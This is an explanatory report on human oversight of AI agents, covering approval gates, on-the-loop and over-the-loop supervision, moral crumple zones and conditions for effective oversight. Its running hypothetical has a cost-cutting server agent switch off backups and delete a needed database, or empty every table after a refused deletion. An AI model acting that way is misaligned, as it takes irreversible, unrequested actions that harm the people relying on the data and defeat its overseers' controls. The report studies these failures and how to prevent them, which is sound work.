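# Human-in-the-Loop Oversight of AI Systems and Its Limits

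## What "a human in the loop" means

"Human in the loop" means that an automated system cannot complete an action until a person decides on it. Engineers, military planners and machine-learning researchers all use the phrase, but for rather different jobs. Two related terms are "human on the loop", where the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene, and "human over the loop", where a person sets goals and limits and reviews the results in aggregate.

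The differences between these arrangements matter more now that companies run AI agents. These are programs, usually built around a large language model, that carry out many steps towards a goal without a person specifying each one. For example, an agent might manage a company's servers and payments, with instructions to keep costs down. It finds a database that no program has read for ninety days, calculates the storage cost, and is about to delete the database. The finance team opens that database once a year for the tax return, but the logs do not show this.

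### Where the person stands

The loop is a cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. The agent reads logs and bills, picks a next step, and runs a command that changes something on the servers. The change shows up in the logs, and the cycle starts again.

When a person is in the loop, the software stops before deleting a database, shows an engineer the command, and waits for her consent. This step is called an approval gate. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, offer a causal test, under which a person is in the loop only if the process can produce no output without her contribution. They describe a person on the loop as a switch rather than a gate. In that case, the agent deletes the database by default, and the engineer at her dashboard can stop it if she notices, but nothing prompts her to look. *Architecting Human-AI Cocreation for Technical Services* (2025) makes a similar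 distinction, in which a supervisor on the loop steps in on her own judgement, not at the system's request.

If the engineer falls asleep, the database survives with a human in the loop but is deleted with a human on the loop. By this test, a message announcing that the deletion will run in ten minutes unless someone objects gives the engineer only a veto, though it looks like a request for approval. An influential scale of automation levels puts approval and veto one level apart: at level 5 the computer acts if the human approves, and at level 6 the human has a limited time to veto. Baum and Laux object that the scale treats a difference in kind as one more step. They seem right, at least for irreversible actions, since failing to respond prevents the action at level 5 but allows it at level 6.

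A manager who is over the loop never sees the individual deletion. She writes rules beforehand (no deletion without a backup, no payment above €5,000) and reads a summary on Fridays. Her backup rule may still save the database. Baum and Laux classify both tasks as "on the loop", calling the first its anticipatory mode and the second its asynchronous mode. A separate name is still useful because she oversees the decisions as a group rather than one at a time.

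*What does "human in the loop" actually mean?* (Saxton, 2026) uses "out of the loop" for systems where nobody can intervene in time to matter.

These labels apply to individual actions rather than whole systems, so "we have a human in the loop" means little unless the speaker names the action. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes, reroutes around traffic unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to step in. The server agent could likewise need consent for deletions, make small payments while someone watches, and restart crashed servers unsupervised.

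The person can also do more than approve or block the agent's actions. If the agent only reports that the database looks unused, and the engineer weighs this and types the command herself, the agent is an adviser. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026), following Natarajan and colleagues, calls this "AI in the loop" and keeps "human in the loop" for systems where the AI drives the decisions and people are involved selectively. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, distinguish more finely between prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. In the database example, the agent estimates that nobody will need the database (prediction), suggests deleting it (recommendation), settles on deleting it (decision) and runs the command (execution). An approval gate has to come before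 execution.

Practitioners mostly treat having a human in the loop as a temporary stage. Nearly all the people *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) draws on agree that in-the-loop is today's default, and many expect a move to on-the-loop. One of them, speaking about the energy industry, wants people in the loop at the start and expects to "incrementally release the human" as confidence grows.

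### Three lineages of one phrase

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the current usage of "a human in the loop" to aviation, autonomous weapons and machine learning, and the person has a different job in each field.

In aviation and plant control, the operator's job is to prevent accidents. By the early 1980s, computers were doing much of the moment-to-moment control of aircraft and power stations. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, call the operator's remaining role supervisory control. A computer closes the loop through its own sensors and effectors (the parts that act on the world), while a person sets the starting conditions, watches, and adjusts now and then. The operator's work is a cycle of five activities: planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening when necessary,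 and learning from the experience to plan better. In their simplest case, a lift's doors close automatically, and an operator, who is on the loop in the terms above, presses "door open" to reverse the closing when a passenger is about to step in.

*Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, a NASA report (Billings, 1991), describes both arrangements in aviation, calling them management by consent and management by exception. Under management by consent, the automation works towards goals the pilot has set but needs the pilot's approval before each new phase of flight or certain critical procedures. The Airbus A320, for example, would not begin a programmed descent from cruising altitude until the pilot enabled it. Under management by exception, the automation flies the whole mission unless the pilot objects. Billings also reports that Douglas, the maker of the MD-11 airliner, did not fully automate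 any task with an irreversible effect on the aircraft's ability to complete its mission. Deleting a database that has no backup is similarly irreversible.

In weapons systems, the human in the loop authorises force. The phrase "positive human action" often accompanies "human in the loop" in this field, and LIMSWiki's *Human in the loop* illustrates it with the US Navy's Aegis combat system. In one mode, Aegis prepares an entire engagement by itself, but an operator must take an action to fire. Other weapons can fire without one. Saxton describes the Phalanx, a shipboard gun at sea since 1980, which in automatic mode searches, tracks, fires and assesses the kill with no human input, because a sea-skimming missile leaves two or three seconds to react. People decide when to switch it on and off. Saxton notes that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not use the phrase "human in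 the loop" and instead asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which depend on the context.

The weapons sense also requires human authorization, which the cockpit sense does not. A pilot who catches a fault has done the job, whoever gave the original instruction. But a weapons officer's consent matters even when the machine has picked the right target, because someone with authority must decide to fire.

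In machine learning, the person's job is to improve the model. People label training examples, or they rate a model's answers and developers train the model to produce more of what the raters preferred. In one common set-up, active learning, the software repeatedly sends a human annotator the examples it is least certain about. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) objects to most talk of loops but accepts that this one is real, since feedback repeatedly goes in and a changed model comes out. It adds that nobody designed learning loops to provide oversight. The people who rated the server agent's practice answers have never heard of the finance team's database and have no power over it.

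A single click can now serve all three purposes. When the engineer refuses the deletion, she prevents an accident and withholds an authorisation, and the developer may later use her refusal as training data. Mitchell and colleagues point out that she is often the agent's user too, so the person guarding against the agent's mistakes also wants its work finished. This report covers the aviation and weapons senses of the term, as applied to AI systems in operation.

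### Control and oversight

People use "human oversight" for nearly everything described so far. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) think this hides a useful distinction between control and oversight. By control they mean operational measures that act on the system before or during an action to try to prevent a failure. Oversight consists of review, audit and correction, either after the fact or at the level of policy and governance. It works by detecting failures, repairing them, or giving people reasons to avoid future ones.

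On this account, denying the agent permission to delete anything is control, and so is the approval gate. An auditor who reads the month's logs, finds the deletion and gets the rule changed is doing oversight, as is the board that decides whether the agent should handle payments at all.

Oversight and control depend on each other. Oversight can prevent harm only by triggering a control. If an alarm flags an unusual burst of deletions and the engineer freezes the agent's account, the freeze is the control. When oversight comes too late to prevent the harm, the outcome depends largely on whether anyone can undo the act. Manheim and Homewood mention bank fraud, which the bank sometimes detects after the transaction but in time to reverse it. The company might similarly recover a mistaken payment, but it can restore the deleted database only if a copy exists.

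The boundary between oversight and control is not sharp. Manheim and Homewood also recognise "active" oversight, in which a person watches in real time and steps in, and stepping in is hard to tell from control. Their example is a factory line with an inspector at the end who pulls out defective goods. One can describe the line as a production system with a separate overseer, or as one larger system with a human in the loop. They leave the choice to management but insist that it matters because it affects how people run the line.

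Baum and Laux draw the boundary by causal position rather than timing. In their scheme, an overseer is always "on the loop", meaning that she is prepared and able to correct a process that would run without her. Someone who must click before anything happens is part of the process. She may also oversee it, but that is a second role with its own demands. The two schemes disagree about where real-time monitoring belongs, but neither counts an approval click in itself as oversight. In the broader everyday sense, an overseer is anyone responsible for approving, correcting or stopping the system, and this sense is more useful for asking whether such a person helps.

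### More loops than one

Real agents rarely have just one decision and one point where a person can step in, as the database example has had so far.

Wilson and colleagues observe that the loop in the original engineering diagrams had a return path, with information flowing in from the sensors and instructions flowing back to the actuators. They would say that a system that scores job applicants has nothing comparable, because its verdict does not routinely travel back to the sources of its data. They also note that keeping a colleague "in the loop" ordinarily means keeping her informed, without expecting her to act. An engineer who receives a copy of every message from the agent is in the loop in that sense and may have no power to stop the agent. The complaint about the missing return path fits the server agent less well, since it changes the servers it reads. The difficulty in its case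 is that there are a great many such loops.

Suppose the deletion is step 212 of an agent's overnight work. At step 40, the agent listed the databases. At step 95, it read ninety days of traffic and marked this one as unused. At step 140, it switched off nightly backups for every database marked unused, to save storage. At step 212, the engineer sees a request to remove an unused database. She is in the loop for the deletion, but she had no part in the two steps that made it dangerous, which were marking the database as unused and stopping its backups.

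Requiring approval at every step would send her hundreds of requests in a night, so someone has to choose which steps need it. IMDA, the Singapore authority that wrote the country's governance framework for AI agents, advises organisations to define checkpoints for human approval at significant points, such as high-stakes or irreversible actions. That rule would catch step 212 but might well miss step 140, which anyone could have reversed at the time. Manheim and Homewood make a related criticism of the usual ladders of autonomy, which borrow a military cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. They argue that the ladders show this cycle as a single loop with people inside or outside it, and neglect the "orient" phase, in which the system forms its picture of the situation, as it did at step 95.

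Using several agents adds another difficulty. Mitchell and colleagues describe pipelines with separate planners, executors and evaluators, and groups of agents under an orchestrator, a program that assigns the tasks. Failures can arise between agents when one doesn't pass on information that another needs, or the other doesn't request it. The company might run one agent for payments, with records showing that the finance department renews the database's licence every spring, and another for servers, which never queries those records. Even if each agent has its own gate and its own attentive engineer, neither approval request will mention the renewals.

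The older engineering literature was less committed to a single loop than the phrase "a human in the loop" suggests. Sheridan and Hennessy drew one supervisor above many subsystems, with feedback at three speeds: very short cycles for monitoring and small adjustments, longer ones for intervening and giving new instructions, and the longest for learning and planning. They assumed that the supervisor could not be aware of everything at once. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) extends the idea to loops of requirements, design, development, deployment, use, operations and governance. On that view, the company had several chances to protect its database before the night in question, including when someone decided that an agent assigned to cut costs could also switch off backups.

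## What the human is there to achieve

An engineer who approves every deletion an AI server agent proposes is useless for catching its mistakes, but she may be doing all the company asked if it only wants a named person to answer for the deletions. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, complain that policymakers who call for a human rarely specify the human's role, and unless they do, nobody can tell whether adding the person worked. They list nine roles a human might play in an automated decision, some admirable and some not. Davidovic (2023), in *On the purpose of meaningful human control of AI*, makes a similar complaint about "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate over autonomous weapons. She distinguishes five purposes, which call for different designs.

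### Purposes and how to test them

The most familiar purpose is catching errors, which Crootof and colleagues call a corrective role. Michigan's unemployment agency went without this check when it used a system called MIDAS to find benefit fraud. With no person involved at any step, the software accused people, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that many of them never checked, and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds when no answer came. A later audit found that 93% of these accusations were wrong. When a human reviewer was involved, 44% were wrong, which is still a terrible error rate. Human review serves its corrective purpose if the person and the machine together make fewer mistakes than the machine alone on the same cases. The Michigan figures suggest that reviewers helped but don't prove it, because the agency may have sent them different kinds of cases.

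When the human is there to stop irreversible acts, success depends on her catch rate (the share of harmful proposed actions that she blocks) among actions that nobody can undo, rather than among all errors. If the engineer approved a hundred wrong payments, all of which the bank could reverse, but blocked the one deletion that would have destroyed the tax records, her overall catch rate would be low, but she would still have prevented the worst loss. The nearest category in Crootof and colleagues is the resilience role, in which a person is the backstop when automation breaks down. Their example is a pilot who takes over from an autopilot that has sent the plane into a nosedive.

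People also supply judgement where nobody has fully written down the goal. Software may estimate the risk of a medical treatment on the assumption that doctors can give a blood transfusion if necessary. Crootof and colleagues point out that this assumption is reasonable for most patients but wrong for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions, and that a doctor who knows her patient will adjust the estimate. Similarly, the server agent's instruction to keep costs down left out the tax return. One could test whether a person serves this purpose by looking at the cases where she departs from the machine's recommendation, and asking whether she was responding to something the instructions omitted or just to her own habits. With too much tailoring, the system stops treating like cases alike.

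A related job for the human is to correct bias, since an algorithm can be accurate about its data and still reproduce a pattern that society rejects. Lawmakers in the EU and Colorado may have had bias in mind when they required a person to verify facial recognition matches, since the software errs more often on Black women than on white men.

Another aim is to give people someone to hold responsible. The test is whether, after a harm, anyone can point to a person who had the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. A doctor whose software only presents information for her to weigh may well pass. Davidovic separates this from accountability in the narrower sense of knowing why the decision was A rather than B. A technical tool can sometimes provide that explanation, but for now no tool can be the one to blame. The responsible person need not be the one who approves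 the system's decisions, however. Under strict liability (liability without proof of fault), the law could treat the system's owner as the one in control.

The argument from dignity concerns the person affected by the decision. Its strong form holds that a machine that makes an important decision about someone reduces that person to data, so a human decision-maker shows respect simply by being human. On this view, a person only has to make the decision, even if they make it badly. Davidovic notes that most accounts of dignity call for a human at the final step in using lethal force. Crootof and colleagues find a weaker form more acceptable, in which the human matters because of what they do for the affected person, such as considering individual circumstances or allowing a challenge. This version fails if nothing the affected person says could change the result.

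A closely related role, which they call justificatory, is to give reasons for decisions. A prisoner who knows why the board refused parole can decide whether to accept the decision or contest it. They cite a study by Kirsten Martin and Ari Ezra Waldman in which people saw legal decisions as less legitimate when AI played a larger part in them. But the source of the data affected people's judgments far more than whether a person or a machine made the decision.

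The least demanding role for the human is to slow a process down, which Crootof and colleagues call a friction role. Websites make visitors pick out the pictures of a pipe so that software cannot complete a transaction alone, and a regulator could slow high-frequency trading by requiring a person to approve each trade. The role succeeds if the delay gives someone time to notice or prevent a harm. The person does not need good judgment, and sometimes a mandatory waiting period would work as well.

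None of the nine roles quite covers keeping power in human hands. Davidovic comes closer with democratic engagement and consent, where the people subject to an algorithm understand it well enough to accept or challenge it. Humans keep power only if the people affected, or officials who answer to them, can overturn a decision or get rid of the system, even when its decisions are good. Employees can also refuse to carry out bad orders, and automation could remove that check.

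### Roles that pull apart

The remaining roles that Crootof and colleagues describe do less to improve the decision. A person in a stand-in role is there to show that somebody has done something about the risks of automation, whether or not it helps. Crootof and colleagues suspect that many humans in the loop are there for this reason. A "warm body" role protects a job, and they find it entirely predictable that the American Medical Association, which represents doctors, prefers the term "augmented intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". A person in an interface role connects the public to the software, like a tax adviser who enters a client's details and explains the result.

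One person often fills several roles, and what equips her for one may not help in another. She can correct errors only if she can change the result. She can justify a decision honestly only if she understands how the machine reached it, but she doesn't need the power to alter it. She can absorb blame just by being there, and M.C. Elish and Tim Hwang call a human in that role a "liability sponge". An organisation that wants her for that role has little reason to pay for her training or give her time to think. Crootof and colleagues describe a clerk at a motor vehicle office who can only answer complaints with "that's all the computer will let me do", and who takes the blame anyway.

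The stated reason for having a human in the loop is also sometimes not the real one. For example, a driver may sit in an automated truck because a union wanted to save his job, while everyone says he is there to catch errors. The debate will then be about his alertness, and nobody will consider demanding better software, which might prevent more accidents.

### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) applies the term to a human operator who takes the blame for a failure she had limited control over, which protects the technology's reputation.

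One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 between Rio de Janeiro and Paris, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The autopilot could not work without that reading, so the pilots had to take over, without the protection that normally stops them from stalling the aircraft. One of the junior pilots pulled the nose up when he needed to lower it. The cockpit design made the mistake hard to discover. Neither pilot could feel through his own controls what the other was doing, and at one point one was pushing forward while the other pulled back. When the nose rose far enough, the computer rejected the reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Each time a pilot made the correct move and lowered the nose, the warning came back. The plane hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the tubes froze.

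French investigators described a combination of causes, including poor training and the way the aircraft's systems gave feedback, but American news coverage concentrated on the pilots. In the second half of a CNN story, Elish found that Airbus had already recognised the icing problem and was replacing the tubes, though not yet on this plane. US regulations also made the pilots easy to blame. The pilot in command is directly responsible for the aircraft, and an autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. If the handover itself fails, only the pilot can be found at fault.

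The pilots made the fatal mistake, which she does not deny, but designers, managers and regulators had shaped what the pilots could see and do, and at first they got much less of the blame. On 21 May 2026, the Paris Court of Appeal held Air France and Airbus "solely and entirely responsible" and convicted both of involuntary manslaughter, according to AFP's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026). The companies had blamed pilot error, and a lower court had acquitted them in 2023. The presiding judge said the lower court had ignored the chain of causes within which the pilots acted. Both companies said they would appeal, according to DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026).

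Not every operator ends up in this position. Elish's counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the mid-1980s. By the time the press reported the accidents, months of inquiry had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Operators seem to be most at risk just after a public disaster, when nobody yet knows the cause.

### A reviewer who is worse than the machine

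A human reviewer who is less accurate than the machine can still be worth having to stop irreversible acts, provided she catches some of the machine's worst mistakes. Say an agent proposes 1,000 deletions, of which 10 are wrong. An engineer blocks 6 of those 10, but also blocks 50 that were fine, so she is wrong 54 times and the agent only 10. If both kinds of mistake cost the same, the company should stop using her as a reviewer. But if a wrong refusal wastes €100 of storage and a wrong deletion costs €10,000, mistakes cost the company €100,000 without her and €45,000 with her, plus her time. Where safety is the purpose, Davidovic treats the human's position in the process as a purely empirical question, to be settled by what works.

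Even when a machine is more accurate than people, the need to judge unwritten goals is still a reason to keep a human involved if the measure of accuracy left those goals out. A risk calculator may outperform doctors across thousands of patients and still be wrong about a patient who refuses blood transfusions. This reason no longer holds if the machine also outperforms doctors on the outcomes patients care about.

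Responsibility is a harder purpose to assess. Christen, Burri and colleagues (2023), in *Who is controlling whom?*, hold that moral responsibility for life-and-death decisions in armed conflict, policing and disaster relief should stay with humans. Yet they also consider the reverse of the usual arrangement, with AI controlling the humans. A similar arrangement might suit a weak reviewer, who would make the decision herself while the machine blocked her worst errors. It is difficult to defend keeping a reviewer who makes decisions worse just so that there is someone to blame, which Crootof and colleagues call "probably problematic". The manager who chose to deploy the system could take responsibility instead, without intervening in individual decisions.

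They are more open to losing accuracy for the sake of dignity, which they call "debatably worthwhile". Even if an algorithm predicted reoffending better than a judge (an immense "if", in their view), the value of a human judge who gives reasons might justify keeping her at the centre of sentencing. But a prisoner whom she wrongly keeps in jail also suffers an injury to his dignity. It would help if the algorithm supplied the prediction and the judge heard the defendant and explained the sentence, though she would then have to resist correcting the prediction.

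The human doesn't have to be accurate to slow a process or to keep power in human hands. Similarly, citizens may vote officials out without knowing more than the officials do.

### A machine that never errs

Suppose that the machine is aligned, meaning that it pursues what the people it serves want, and that it never makes a mistake. The engineer then has no errors to catch and no harmful deletions to stop, and any refusal would be a mistake. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) draws the natural conclusion that truly aligning AI with the public good would make oversight of its decisions less necessary, and so reduce the social cost of oversight.

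The meaning of "never errs" is less clear when values conflict. If a city can afford a clinic or a flood wall but not both, there may be no right answer until someone with the authority to decide has done so. The same work warns of "values laundering", in which an AI system settles such a trade-off without people and the choice looks like neutral calculation. On the largest policy questions, it recommends that AI clarify what the decisions are and leave people to make them. An aligned machine might correctly predict what the city's residents would choose, but they would not have made the choice themselves.

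According to *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026), public agencies owe people not only correct answers but also intelligible reasons, records that a court can review, opportunities to be heard when agencies make rules, and human accountability that outsiders can recognise. A perfect machine could probably supply the reasons and the records. In *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability*, Clyde (2021) argues that people want humans involved in decisions because they want decisions that others can justify to them. He would keep automated decisions out of high-risk settings, but only until they "can deliberate with us on our terms". On that view, human approval is a stopgap, whereas the strong form of the dignity argument requires a human decision-maker whatever the machine can do.

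The argument from power also applies to a machine that makes no mistakes. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that even a friendly superintelligence would leave people unfree, and *Freedom, AI and God* (Luck, 2024) sets out his argument in steps. It starts from Philip Pettit's account of freedom as the absence of domination. One agent dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices without the other having any control over this, even if it never does. A horse whose rider lets it wander is not free, because the rider can still pull the reins. People should want to be free, so they should not want anything to dominate them. A superintelligence could interfere with everyone, and nobody could stop it. It would dominate people even if it were benevolent, just as a dictator who acts only in his subjects' interests still dominates them. Sparrow concludes that people should not want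 a superintelligence to exist, however friendly it is.

Luck objects that the argument applies equally to God. An all-powerful and perfectly good God could also interfere with people without being under anyone's control, and nobody could overthrow him, so anyone whom Sparrow convinces should hope that God does not exist. Believers and others who would welcome such a God must reject one of Sparrow's premises. The objection doesn't work against someone who accepts the conclusion, as a consistent republican might, but it does suggest that many people would accept some domination if the ruler were good enough.

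If Sparrow is right, an approval gate doesn't solve the problem, because a person who approves each action but cannot switch the machine off or change its goals is still in its power. A public that can do both may be free without approving any single action. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) takes a compatible view of lawmaking. It suggests that people might not want AI to replace them fully in decisions, even if it were robustly aligned with its users' interests, but that they could benefit from systems that told them which proposed laws affected them. So if the machine were perfect, the case for a human over the loop would be considerably stronger than the case for a human in it.

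### Undeserved trust

A human presence can do harm by reassuring people. Ben Green, whom Crootof and colleagues cite, argues that oversight requirements often legitimise governments' use of faulty algorithms without fixing the faults. Clyde similarly criticises companies that set up a review department but never seriously ask whether they should use the technology. He describes social media moderators who see only the posts software selects for them and who tick boxes under strict instructions. Davidovic suggests that a self-driving car might keep a human backup solely because the appearance of control makes pedestrians trust the car more, even though the backup makes no statistical difference to safety.

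The usual reply is that these objections apply only to nominal oversight. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* describes a literature that has come to agree that involving a person does not guarantee that she is effective, particularly when the system is too fast for her to follow, so control has to be "meaningful". The reply is sound but incomplete. A person who passes the test for her purpose deserves to be trusted, but the public cannot see whether the engineer reads the requests or just clicks, and a company that profits from the appearance of oversight has little reason to tell them.

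Crootof and colleagues suggest that regulators require designers to state what the human is meant to achieve. Designers who defended their description well could get lighter scrutiny, and those who refused or misdescribed the role could face fines or a presumption of bad faith. Making the statement public would also help when the human provides real oversight but people trust them to do something else. For example, a judge who listens to a defendant and explains the sentence has treated him with dignity, but onlookers may wrongly assume she has also checked the algorithm's prediction.

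## The conditions for a human check to reduce harm

A company that puts an engineer in front of its server agent to prevent harm is relying on an argument, usually without spelling it out. The argument has five premises:

1. The agent sometimes proposes a harmful action.
2. A person reviews the action before it takes effect.
3. She recognises that it is harmful.
4. She can refuse it, and does.
5. Her refusals cost less than the harm they prevent.

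If any of the first four conditions is unmet, the check prevents no harm. If only the fifth is unmet, the check prevents some harm but isn't worth having.

### What each premise assumes

Few would dispute that today's agents sometimes propose harmful actions, but the premise also assumes that the harm lies in a single action that somebody could refuse. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener et al., 2026) describes an AI secretary that handles a research-group leader's correspondence. It has a decent reason for each meeting it declines in a given week, such as a full slot or a requester who is a stranger. But students tend to ask at short notice, so a disproportionate share of the refusals falls on them, and the leader cares a great deal about supervising students. A reviewer who approved every refusal would have made no mistake that she could see at the time. The server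 agent's decision to stop backing up unused databases was similar, since it did no damage until a deletion followed.

The second premise is that the reviewer has enough time. An approval gate makes the agent wait for a click, but a person can click without reviewing anything. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists oversaw an AI system that had graded student tests. They had 20 minutes for two exercises with 41 answers each, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every test anyway, and found this ineffective and frustrating.

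A reviewer also needs to recognise when an action is harmless. If she refuses everything, she catches every harmful action but stops the agent from doing anything. Measuring her accuracy therefore requires both her catch rate and the share of harmless actions she blocks by mistake.

The fourth premise combines two separate conditions, the ability to refuse and the willingness to do so. A person may have only one of them, and the remedy depends on which is missing. For example, better software won't help an engineer who is afraid of her manager.

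An approval gate is a safe design only if doing nothing is safe. This last premise is easiest to overlook when refusing just means that nothing happens. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) discusses the 2019 fire at Notre-Dame Cathedral, where doing nothing was not safe. The detection system sent a short message, "fire", to a monitoring office without giving the exact location. To avoid false callouts, fire alarms in France never notify the fire brigade automatically, so somebody had to go and look first. The employee on duty, who was on his third day in the job, phoned a guard, who climbed to the wrong attic, in the building next door. The brigade got its call more than thirty minutes after the first detection, when the cathedral's attic was already ablaze. As its designers intended, the human check held back an action until someone had confirmed that it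 was justified, but here the action was calling the fire brigade, which would have limited the damage.

### Four requirements for the person

Both the engineer herself and the position her employer puts her in affect whether she recognises a harmful action and refuses it. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) propose that an overseer is effective if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. They take reducing risk to be the main aim of oversight and derive the four requirements from that aim.

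Causal power means that the engineer can make a difference to the risk. Watching isn't enough, and neither is what they call a pseudo-option, such as a stop button that doesn't work. Suppose she refuses to let the agent delete the database. The agent still has the task of cutting storage costs and permission to empty individual tables without asking. By morning it has emptied all of them, so her refusal didn't prevent the data loss.

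Epistemic access means that the overseer knows enough about the situation to recognize an imminent risk and the action that would avert it. The engineer in the original example lacks it because the deletion request leaves out the yearly tax return and the missing backups. Even with complete authority over the agent, she could approve the deletion in good faith.

Self-control means that she can decide on any of the actions open to her and carry it out. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone who oversees a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. With the server agent, self-control might fail at four in the morning, when the engineer is so tired that she presses "approve" before taking in the word "delete". Self-control doesn't require slow deliberation. Sterz and colleagues count a factory worker who hits the stop button by reflex, just before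 a robot would injure someone, as having made a real decision.

An overseer has fitting intentions when she wants to reduce risk and gives proper weight to other people's interests. An engineer may know that somebody in finance probably uses the database and approve the deletion anyway, because her bonus depends on how much storage the company saves. Sterz and colleagues discuss a similar conflict in hiring, where one person has to prevent unfairness and also invite only the best candidates. Accountability may make an overseer pay more attention if she has to explain her decisions, but if she must file a report whenever she overrules the machine, she may let a bad decision pass to avoid the paperwork. Faas and colleagues add that her motivation depends on how her employer designs the job, so a company can't rely on her character alone.

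On this account, the first three requirements are also the conditions for moral responsibility. Sterz and colleagues conclude that an effective overseer is a morally responsible one with fitting intentions. An operator in Elish's moral crumple zone can therefore be excused by the same lack of information that made her ineffective. If the engineer approved the deletion because nobody gave her the relevant facts, the company can't consistently say that she lacked the information to prevent the loss and that the loss was her fault.

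*Don't blame me* (2026) found that, among people overseeing a drone that crashed, those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash than those who had one. These feelings don't measure actual control, but they may affect behaviour, since someone who thinks her decision changes nothing has little reason to read the request.

Sterz and colleagues don't specify how much of each of the four requirements an overseer needs in a given job. They ask for "sufficient" knowledge and "fitting" intentions, and they treat effectiveness as a matter of degree. They defend this vagueness by arguing that a factory robot and a university admissions tool require different things of an overseer. That seems reasonable, but it makes the list much more useful for diagnosing a failure than for predicting one. The list also covers only part of the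 argument for a human check, because even if the engineer met all four requirements, the burden of reviewing every action might still outweigh the benefit.

### Tracking and tracing

An older account starts from the system instead of the overseer. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) wrote *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* for the debate on autonomous weapons, in which many governments had endorsed "meaningful human control" without defining it. They argue that being in the loop isn't sufficient for control, since a person may have too little information or too few options, or may just press a button by reflex when a light comes on. They propose two necessary conditions for control, based on a philosophical theory of when people control their own actions.

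The first condition, tracking, is that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts about its environment. According to Baum and colleagues, a system tracks a reason if it would behave differently were the reason different. The server agent fails this test because it deletes a database that finance needs and would have done the same if finance had not needed it.

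The second condition, tracing, is that what the system does can be traced back to at least one person in the chain of design and use who properly understands it. *Meaningful human control* (2021) specifies that this understanding must be both moral and technical. The person need not be the engineer who approves the action. If a designer knew that a ninety-day window would miss anything people use once a year and released the agent anyway, the deletion traces to the designer.

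Unlike the account from Sterz and colleagues, tracking doesn't require anyone to intervene. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* points out that classic engineering theories define control by the causal link between controller and machine, while its own theory relies mainly on whether the machine's behaviour varies with the controller's reasons. An agent that reliably left alone every database people needed would satisfy tracking even if nobody reviewed its actions. Tracing can hold even when every harmful action goes through, because its purpose is to ensure that a person can answer for the system rather than to catch errors. Tracking is therefore the more useful condition for reducing harm, though it sets a goal for the combined system of person and machine without explaining how to reach it.

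It also leaves open whose reasons count and which ones. Baum and colleagues draw on a distinction between proximal reasons, which bear on the immediate action, and distal reasons, such as plans, values and the duties of a role. A self-driving car can brake, merge and yield perfectly and still ignore its owner's wish to arrive safely rather than quickly. The AI secretary likewise responds well to the reasons for declining each meeting but not to the leader's commitment to her students.

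The philosopher Herman Veluwenkamp argues that a system under meaningful control should track what people have reason to do, not merely what motivates them. But he sees a problem, because some of these reasons apply to everyone. If everyone has a reason to prevent a disaster, a system that responds to that reason isn't thereby responding to any particular person, so tracking can't show who is in control. Baum and colleagues reply that the relevant reasons come with a role, as when the group leader has to mentor these students because she supervises them. They accept that this limits the theory to cases where someone has such a role. The dispute matters less for the narrower aim of preventing harm, since the database is preserved no matter whose reason the system responds to.

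Another open question is whether the conditions can be met by degrees. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026), which adapts them to scientific research, notes that the original account doesn't make this clear. The answer matters to a company choosing between two imperfect arrangements, because a yes-or-no test would fail both without showing which gives the company more control.

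Baum and colleagues propose writing the distal reasons down before the agent starts, in a document they call a normative agenda. It covers what the agent is for, what it may and may not do, which considerations it should weigh when the rules don't give an answer, and when it must hand a decision to a person. The last part brings back the approval gate, with conditions set in advance. For the server agent, the agenda might require the engineer's consent whenever the agent proposes to delete something whose backups it has switched off. After each run, the person in charge inspects what happened and revises the agenda. Much still depends on that person noticing, for example, that students are missing out after a week of declined meetings.

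### The Dagstuhl framework

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework for effective oversight that came out of a meeting of researchers from computer science, psychology, philosophy and law at Schloss Dagstuhl, Germany, in the summer of 2025. It defines oversight as effective to the extent that it makes harms less likely and less severe. Sterz and colleagues, several of whose ideas the framework builds on, instead judge effectiveness by the condition of the overseer.

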